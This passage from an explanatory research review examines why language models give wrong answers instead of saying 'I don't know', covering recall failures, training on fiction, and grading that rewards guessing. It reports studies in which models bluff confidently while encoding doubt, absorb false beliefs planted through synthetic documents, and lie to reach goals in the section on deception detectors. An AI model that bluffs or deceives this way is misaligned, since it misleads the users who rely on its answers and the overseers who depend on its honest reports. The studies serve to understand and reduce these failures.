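The first was extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a set of difficult factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler, template-based ones (EntityQuestions). A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered. With its usual reasoning, the model averaged 27.9% and 56.9%. Much of the gain in single answers therefore came from text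 with no relevant content, and recreating the original context cannot explain that part.

The second was the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did clearly better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, it answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when given the extracted facts minus the one about the tenth king, but with filler of similar length it named the seventh king. An encyclopedia might well list the kings in order too, so this case closely fits the idea of a recreated context.

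Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the difficult questions, the model's final answers were right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller difference when they compared attempts at the same question.

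Some kinds of reasoning help more than others. Calderon and colleagues found that asking most Gemma 3 models to think step by step made them more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to be right consistently. This looks like more varied guessing rather than better recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the same request raised recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions for GPT-OSS-20B, a model already trained to reason.

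### Experiments that control how a model learned a fact

Outsiders don't know exactly how a commercial model's training text worded a fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem by teaching invented capitals to small open models. In the first stage, one copy of a model saw a set of capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while another saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned new capitals from identical statements.

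Both copies could then complete "The capital of X is" for nearly all the new facts. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had seen, the first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%. Four times as much training on the new facts left the first copy at 0%. The first-stage facts didn't even have to be true: practice with wrong capitals raised the score to 64%, and practice with currencies raised it to 90%. The models had evidently learned how to respond to a form of request, separately from any particular fact. (Replacing the hidden state just before the answer with one from a prompt that worked also restored recall.)

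The last few words of the prompt mattered most. In a related experiment with five kinds of facts, ending the failing prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. This seems to conflict with WikiProfile, where Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between bookish and everyday wording in any of 104 comparisons. Large assistant models have probably seen so many forms of question that they resemble the second copy. Even with practice, though, the second copy completed "X's capital is" correctly only 16.5% of the time.

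These results are the clearest evidence that a reasonable question can fail to retrieve a stored fact. The main experiment used Pythia, a base model, so rewards for confident answers can't have caused the failure. But Jang and colleagues taught the facts in a single fixed sentence, and real training text varies much more.

### How small a hint is enough

If a model has stored an answer but can't start producing it, a small hint should be enough to elicit it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied only the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers at least two tokens long. Supplying a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

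A first token also reveals something about the answer. Someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing it. To check for this, Sok and colleagues gave four models both the correct start and the start of a wrong answer of the same type, chosen so that the model had considered the two starts about equally likely. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where 50% would be chance. So the models often have some information about the right answer beyond the hint, but the preference is modest, and some of the corrected errors may well be good guesses. Llama-3.1 8B's own wrong start usually scored higher than the correct one, which is why the model couldn't find the answer unaided.

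Training can also make answers easier to reach. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward three models for correct short answers given without written reasoning. On facts that the training questions didn't cover, accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% on one set of questions. The original models could usually produce the same right answers when given 256 attempts per question, so the training mostly turned unlikely correct answers into the most likely ones. It brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models had rarely been right before training.

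Yang and colleagues caution that finding an answer among many samples doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Still, their result suggests that models could recall much more than they do after ordinary post-training, and that rewards can improve their recall.

### Stored fact or informed guess

The claim that leading models encode 95 to 98% of the facts depends on the passage test. A hundred words of context can help a model recall a fact, but they also narrow down the possible answers. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) distinguishes exact recall from shallow rules of thumb and guessing, any of which can produce the right word. In an example from *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), a model whose training data never stated where a person was born might still output "Rome" because the person's name is Italian.

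Calderon and colleagues anticipated this problem. They had a language model reject facts that a reader could guess from the passage, for example, that an airline based in Johannesburg is in South Africa. But the screening relied on that model's judgement, and the instructions it was given were fairly lenient. One of their examples of an acceptable item describes a stadium in Athens that was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". Someone who had never heard of the stadium might well guess that.

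Two results suggest that guessing isn't the main explanation. Gemma 3 1B was given the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. Reasoning, which the models did without the passage, also recovered far more of the facts that had passed the encoding test than of those that had failed it. Neither result is decisive, because larger models also guess better, as the larger OLMo 2 models did on events after their release, and facts that are easy to guess from a passage may also be easy to reason out. A stronger check would run the same test on passages about events after a model's training and subtract the success rate there from the 95 to 98%.

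Even if guessing accounts for some of that figure, the lost-key explanation holds for a substantial share of wrong answers. It also fits the probe results, since a different prompt might elicit a fact that only a probe seems able to find.

### Why a failed recall doesn't sound like one

Without assuming misguided rewards or a faulty internal check, the recall view can explain why models fail to give answers they encode, but not why they fail to express doubt they encode. WikiProfile can't show whether the models would have said they were unsure, because its prompts told them to respond only with the answer, which discouraged hedging.

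Sok and colleagues found that models often show signs of uncertainty when recall fails, yet still give wrong answers. They measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. This spread predicted whether the answer would be right, with AUCs between about 0.6 and 0.85 on English questions. Some token always has the highest logit, so a model that can't retrieve "Oasis" will still write something. But it could write "I don't know", and a failure to retrieve the right name doesn't explain why a wrong name should score higher than that.

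## The view that training on fiction teaches models to make things up

One proposed reason models write a wrong name instead of "I don't know" is that they are trained partly on fiction, where an invented name is often appropriate. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) point out that many stories are appealing because of their fabricated details, and suggest that a model's skill at producing such details may carry over to tasks where they are unwanted.

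The view makes two independent claims, the first of which is about pretraining. A base model learns to continue encyclopedias, but also novels, satire and honest mistakes. Good predictions are mostly true statements when the text so far reads like a chemistry textbook, but they can include a plausible birthplace for someone who never existed when it reads like a novel about a chemist. The model's output would then depend on what is true only when the context calls for it.

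The other part of the view concerns post-training, which often includes creative tasks. Suppose a user asks for a story about Marta Obrecht, the invented chemist. The internal signal that her name is unfamiliar should lead the model to say "I don't know" when the question is factual, but it should have no effect on a story. If the reward model gives vivid detail higher scores, a story with the line "She moved to Leiden in 1931 with one suitcase" will beat one that mentions that no record of her exists. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that the signal influences the output less. The model uses the same weights to answer factual questions, so the signal may lose influence there too.

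This view would explain unexpressed doubt fairly directly. The signal of doubt stays in the hidden states because nothing rewards removing it, but it no longer changes the answer. The view explains unexpressed answers less well, because even novels usually give Canberra as the capital of Australia.

### How often a model would mistake a question for fiction

Suppose that a share f of a model's tasks reward invention, the rest reward accuracy, and the model misjudges which kind it faces with probability e. With f = 0.2 and e = 0.05, 1,000 tasks include 800 factual ones, and the model handles 40 of those as fiction. It also handles 190 of the 200 creative tasks as fiction, as it should. So 40 of its 230 inventions, or 17%, are in the wrong place. In general:

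factual questions handled as fiction, as a share of all tasks = (1 − f) × e

For any single factual question the chance is simply e, so the important question is what determines e. If the model judges the kind of task from its context, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of fiction = f / (1 − f) × (frequency of this context in creative tasks ÷ its frequency in factual tasks)

The table shows the chance that the model treats a factual question as fiction, assuming its behavior matches these odds exactly.

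| Context of the question | f = 0.2 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No clue: equally common in both kinds of task | 20% | 10% |
| Weak clue: 4 times as common in factual tasks | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Strong clue: 100 times as common in factual tasks | 0.25% | 0.11% |

Halving the share of creative tasks roughly halves the error, while a clear clue nearly eliminates it. (A model that always chose the likelier kind of task would never make this mistake in any of these cases, so the view also needs models to mix the two modes to some degree.)

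### Base models that continue false history without doubt

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese, China's literary language until the early 20th century. The 1.56 billion tokens included histories, Buddhist sutras, medical works and poems, and the model had no post-training. They then gave it 92 descriptions of real events, 92 of events that never happened, and 92 that added an invented action to a real event. For example, they took the fact that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination and added that he presented the art of flying.

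Perplexity is higher the less probable a text is under a model. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The descriptions' perplexity averaged 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for false ones (2.39 times the average for real events) and 132.8 for the mixtures (4.24 times).

The model's answers contained no matching expression of doubt. Phrases such as "not known" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions and 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in classical texts, where officials often say "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model, they argue, learned the phrase as a courtesy. They treat the difference as only suggestive because it came from seven successive stages of one training run.

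This supports the idea that a base model's expressions of doubt follow the habits of its training text. But perplexity here measures how improbable a sentence written by the researchers is under the model, not how uncertain the model is about its own answer. It may also depend more on how often a phrase appears in the training text than on whether the phrase is true. The phrase for one real event, a general setting out from Longxi, appears there 40 times.

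The study also gives some reason to think that models can make things up without being trained on fiction. False history was 1.57 times as surprising as real history to a Japanese model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia and web text, yet the model expressed doubt in fewer than 1% of its answers. Encyclopedias rarely contain "I don't know" either. GPT-2 XL, trained on web pages, continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

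Unlike Chen and colleagues' study, *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) varies the amount of fiction in training. It compares two versions of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. Both were trained on the same amount of text, but only one was trained on novels. The version without novels predicted Wikipedia text better overall, and proper names were among the words that the version with novels predicted worst. These results fit the fiction view, but the version with novels was also trained on less Wikipedia text, which could explain them by itself.

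### Personas

If truth matters only in some contexts, a model must have some way to recognise them. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model could do so using features that reliable sources tend to share, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The model could learn to group such sources into a truthful "persona", infer from a prompt which persona to imitate, and answer accordingly.

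They tested this with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe that read only the question could predict, better than chance, whether the coming answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning the model on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement. The model may have learned some shortcuts, though, because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA.

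Joshi and colleagues also trained a very small model on equations from imaginary sources. Each equation used an operator with a correct and an incorrect meaning, so that "3 op 2" might equal 5 or 1. Some sources usually used the correct meaning and others the incorrect one. Just before the model answered, probes could recover the correct result 92 to 100% of the time and the incorrect result 79 to 96% of the time, whichever kind of source the prompt named. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation succeeded less than 50% of the time. The model apparently calculated both answers and gave the one that suited the source, so the correct answer went unexpressed when the context called for an unreliable source.

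The persona account is therefore better at explaining why models fail to give answers they encode than why they fail to express doubt they encode. Joshi and colleagues restrict it to falsehoods that appear in the training text, such as popular myths, and exclude details that a model fabricates. Nobody wrote that Marta Obrecht moved to Leiden in 1931, so a model that fabricates this detail has no unreliable source to imitate.

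### What creative writing and wrong answers share

The most direct evidence from inside modern assistant models comes from Glazer and colleagues, who studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the output of one small part of a model at a time, either an attention head or a quarter of an MLP, with its average value and measured how much less creative the model's stories became. They then disabled the ten parts that affected creativity most while the model answered factual questions.

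Disabling several of these ten parts raised accuracy well above the levels seen when disabling 200 randomly chosen parts. For example, Llama had named Greedo as the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, but with one attention head disabled, it correctly named Jabba the Hutt.

They also steered the models along a "creativity" direction. To find it, they asked each model for stories from the same sets of words, with and without an instruction to be unconventional, and took the difference between the average hidden states. The table shows TriviaQA accuracy when they subtracted or added this direction at the strongest setting they tried.

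| | Away from creativity | No steering | Towards creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 54.2% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| The other | 50.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |

The creativity direction was also similar to a direction that separated the hidden states of wrong answers from those of right ones. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. A direction for positive and negative sentiment showed no such similarity to either of these directions.

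So creative writing and factual error overlap inside these models, and changing one changes the other. The experiments don't show whether fiction in training caused the overlap, because they used models that were already trained and didn't vary the training. Another explanation is that the direction may partly represent avoiding the most expected continuation, since the creative prompts told the models to avoid the obvious storyline. The most expected continuation is often correct in a trivia quiz, so steering away from it would lower accuracy even in a model trained without fiction. The model also had the answer "Jabba the Hutt" and didn't give it, but the experiments counted right and wrong answers and didn't measure doubt.

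### Whether lessons from fiction stay in fiction

The post-training part of the view assumes that habits learned in creative tasks spread to factual ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Believe It or Not* by training models on thousands of synthetic documents that stated something false, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The models then used the false fact in recipes, code and estimates. A disclaimer at the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted the document to make models believe something false, made little difference except for the most blatant falsehoods. The models could recognise such documents as false when asked, but training on them still made the models believe the false fact.

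The result was different when the training examples were conversations with instructions to pretend that certain claims, labeled as false, were true. Once the researchers removed these instructions, the model no longer repeated the false claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play and did not change its ordinary factual answers.

Creative tasks in post-training look more like the second experiment, because the user openly asks for something made up. That counts against the idea that creative tasks damage factual answers, but the experiment tested whether particular falsehoods carried over. A general habit of inventing details might spread more easily. Pretraining looks more like the first experiment, where falsehoods did carry over. Similarly, *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that training on realistic documents about invented events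 improved a model's answers to questions about those events. But a model that has absorbed a plausible falsehood tends to represent it internally much as it represents true statements, so it has a false belief, in a loose sense, and no internal doubt that its answer could express.

Role-play can also change the internal signal. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a classifier that distinguished true from false answers to yes-or-no questions using Gemma 3 27B's hidden states. They then replayed a conversation in which the model's character makes claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. On questions about the conversation's topic, the classifier's output reversed, so it rated false answers as true. Its output on basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

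A science-fiction story clearly framed as a story had a much weaker effect, which agrees with the prediction that clear cues keep fiction contained. But the reversal is a problem for the fiction view as an explanation of unexpressed doubt, because if a model's internal signal follows the role it is playing, a probe will find no sign of doubt about the false answer.

### Errors where nothing suggests fiction

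Models are usually good at telling real things from fictional ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) took the average probability that Qwen3-8B gave to "real" for 24 real things and subtracted the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score would be 1. The model did well at separating real things from both well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts, and ones made up for the test, such as the Ondari River.

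Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. But those documents presented their content as fact, so the result is better evidence about training on falsehoods than about training on stories. The test also used direct questions about whether each thing was real. A model may answer these correctly and still not use the distinction when a user asks for a date.

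A more serious problem for this view is that models make many errors in plainly factual contexts. Glazer and colleagues told two models to answer each trivia question with a single word or phrase, an instruction that hardly suggests fiction, and both still got about half of the questions wrong. The strongest steering away from creativity that the researchers tried removed only 8 to 9% of those errors. Most of the rest probably have other causes, such as the models never having learned the facts or being unable to retrieve them.

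A defender of the view could reply that training on fiction makes a model's output depend less on its uncertainty in every context, so it can make things up even without mistaking a question for fiction. This version can explain errors in a trivia quiz, but it no longer predicts fewer errors when the cues that a question is factual are clearer. It then predicts much the same behaviour as the view that factual tests reward guessing.

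### An experiment that would decide it

Very little direct evidence supports the fiction view. None of the studies above trained otherwise identical models with and without fiction and compared how much doubt they left unexpressed.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this view in *HARPO*. They used reinforcement learning to reward both good creative writing and faithfulness to a supplied document, and gave the writing reward only when a judge model found no unsupported claims. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with unsupported claims fell from 3.29% to 1.02% on one test, while its creative-writing score rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. Rewarding creativity evidently doesn't have to make a model less faithful if the training also penalises fabrication. However, the same judge supplied the rewards and the measurements, and they ran each experiment only once. They trained one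 comparison model only on writing rewards, which is close to the design needed to test the view, but they measured faithfulness to a document, not uncertainty about stored facts.

In a decisive test, researchers would post-train two copies of one base model on the same factual questions, with the same rewards. One copy would also practise creative tasks, while the other would spend the same amount of training on tasks that involve no invention, such as editing supplied text. Researchers would then ask both copies about people who don't exist and facts that the base model can't recall. They would fit a separate probe for doubt to each copy, because post-training might change the signal, and check that the two probes worked equally well. Finally, they would compare how often each copy's probe indicates doubt while its answer contains no hedge.

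If this happened in 30% of answers from the copy with creative training and 20% from the other, the creative tasks would have caused the 10-point difference. If the fiction view is right, the difference would also shrink when the prompt made clear that the user wanted facts. If the two rates were equal, the post-training part of the view would be wrong, at least for that model and mix of tasks. Testing the pretraining part would be more expensive, because it would require training two base models from scratch on the same amount of factual text, one with novels and one without.

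## The view that grading without credit for "I don't know" teaches guessing

Training on purely factual questions can also teach a model to make things up, if a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer gets no marks. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

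The argument has two steps. First, pretraining produces a model that writes some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Second, the way developers grade models afterwards rewards guessing, which helps those falsehoods persist.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

The pretraining step rests on a proof that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test. It marks a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

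share of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × share of test items it gets wrong − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the share of the model's own text that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, at least twice as much. A model with δ = 0 writes as much text below the threshold as the training data contain. The few valid statements below the threshold can account for very little of that text, so the rest must be errors.

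Take a person whose birthday never appeared in training. With nothing to go on, a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore marks every date as an error, including the true one, which makes up half the test. The valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, and the model must be wrong at least 99.5% of the time. (Picking dates at random, it is wrong 99.7% of the time.)

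The number of such gaps in a model depends on its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing: if 20% of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, about 20% of future observations will be of things not seen at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts corrections that matter more for smaller samples. For a perfectly calibrated model in this example, the bound is about 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

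The bound uses once-mentioned facts only to estimate how many facts a model never saw. It would hold even if the model memorised every once-mentioned fact, so it doesn't imply that models get those facts wrong. This part of the theory therefore concerns facts that models don't know, and explains little about facts that their weights encode.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counts a statement as true only if it is in the training source. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. In the 2025 version, any set of statements can count as errors, as long as the training text contains none of them.

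Kalai and colleagues think false statements are avoidable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors but would predict ordinary text badly, and pretraining rewards good prediction.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, earns about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, while a model that abstains on all of them earns 0.

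Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. If developers want a model to answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). The average score for answering with a chance p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so the 10% guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, apparently a slip.)

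| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Few influential benchmarks give credit for "I don't know". Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give none, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response out of 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors 5 or 6, so a wrong guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

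OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how grading without credit for "I don't know" can distort a ranking. On the difficult SimpleQA questions, o4-mini scored slightly higher than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, with 24% correct against 22%, even though it answered 75% of the questions wrong and the newer model answered 26% wrong. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini.

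The same comparison is some evidence against a strong version of the view, because OpenAI released a model that abstained on half the questions even though leaderboards gave it no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues argue plausibly that developers choose data, methods and models by their benchmark scores, but they don't measure how much those choices affect guessing.

### Training the same model with different rewards

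Experiments on rewards test the incentive more directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two small assistant models under two reward schemes. One gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other differed only in giving 0 for "I don't know".

The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". With the two-level reward, both score −1, so training favors neither. With the three-level reward, the abstention scores higher, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar questions. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, and the model gradually abstains less in such cases.

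The table gives results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the models had no retrieved documents to consult.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
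| Abstaining scores 0 | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

This is the best evidence for the view, because a single change to the reward determined whether the models ever abstained. But a developer might hesitate to make that change. The Qwen model that learned to abstain gave 10 percentage points fewer right answers than the one that learned to guess, so it would rank far lower on an accuracy leaderboard.

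In a further test with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues varied Llama's reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. Much as this predicts, Llama abstained more often as the reward rose, on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions, and its errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and 15.8%.

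Training on mathematics can similarly reduce abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems. They tested the models on word problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of these problems before the training and 8% afterwards.

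Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same model now declined 85% of the unsolvable word problems, but its score on ordinary school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest of the four models barely changed and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems.

The Qwen model also now declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But Shi and colleagues tested no factual questions that have answers, so part of the gain could come from a general tendency to decline anything outside mathematics. The models were learning to detect missing information in a question. They had no incentive to abstain when they lacked a fact themselves, because abstaining on a solvable problem still earned a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer.

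### Paying for honest confidence

A reward can also let a model guess but make it pay for overstating its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a guess with a 10% chance of being right, claiming 90% confidence earns −0.63 on average, while admitting to 10% earns 0.01. With honest confidence the average reward is always the square of the chance of being right, so the model still does best by choosing its most probable answer.

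Replacing the squared term with a logarithmic one would lose this property. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text, which sometimes lacked the evidence needed to answer. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards and 62.1% with the new reward, but the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with ordinary rewards and 0.03 with the new one. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after the new training.

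After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUC of 0.50), but the probabilities of its answer tokens distinguished them fairly well (0.72). Those probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the model did not express in writing. A linear probe on the last layer reached only 0.55, so this kind of training may not always leave a clear signal of doubt in the hidden states.

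A well-calibrated model can still state falsehoods. For example, it can give a wrong birthday and add that it is 10% confident. Whether that is better than "I don't know" depends on whether the reader pays attention to the number.

### Telling models what a wrong answer costs

If training has taught models to treat every question as an exam, telling them about a different grading scheme might change their answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models of the time on SimpleQA. The table gives the models' answers to the plain questions, then their average scores without and with the grading rule stated in the question. These scores deduct one point for each wrong answer.

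| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, rule unstated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when the prompt stated the scoring rule, and they abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero. A model that always abstained would have scored zero, so they still answered far too often.

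In another test, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's errors fell from 44% to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Inconsistency between a model's answers was thus a useful sign of error that a single answer didn't reveal. On a leaderboard that scores only accuracy, this check would still have lowered every model's score.

A smaller comparison in the same paper shows how well a model can judge when it doesn't know an answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the plain questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When told to make its best guess, with no penalty for guessing, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to give, so it had mostly abstained where it should have.

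Models from different companies still differed widely in mid-2026 in how often they gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers, the blog Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5.5 got 57% right, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. These companies publish results on much the same leaderboards, so the leaderboards alone can't explain such large differences.

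### A guess or a lie

A student who bluffs in an exam knows the answer is probably wrong, and some people would call that lying. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers whether the same applies to language models. A student who has no idea who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison" and occasionally gain a point from such guesses, but most would be too embarrassed to try this in an essay. Alexander argues that models feel no such embarrassment and that their training rewards guessing.

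Alexander planned to call the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations", and an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*, had counted hallucinations among the lies that AIs tell. Friends talked him out of the title. A model that invents a name has no better answer to hide, so the name is its real best guess, even though the model encodes that the guess is unlikely to be right.

Pretraining does penalize wrong guesses, contrary to Alexander's claim that they go unpunished there and that this is where the guessing comes from. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001, so a model that puts nearly all the probability on a wrong name is penalized heavily. The model has no option to abstain during pretraining. Wrong guesses go unpunished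 in the right-or-wrong grading that comes later, where they get the same score as no answer.

Alexander writes that features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates, as evidence that the model knows it is guessing. The post doesn't describe the experiment, the model or the features, and such a finding would be hard to interpret even if it did. Researchers often label features automatically, based on the texts in which they are most active. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to stories about liars, to false statements in general, or to claims that the model represents as doubtful, as one would expect it to represent a guess.

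There is also direct evidence that these labels are unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) put models in situations where lying helped them reach a goal, and found that features automatically labelled "deception" were rarely active when the models lied. If such features miss clear cases of lying, their activity when a model invents a birthday is weak evidence that it is lying.

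Lie detectors built in other ways have a similar problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test how well a detector works, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Anthropic reports that earlier detectors trained on one type of lie failed to detect others, and suggests this may be partly because they were trained on lies the model didn't produce itself. Liu and colleagues had already shown that a probe can disagree with a model's output merely because the probe is better calibrated.

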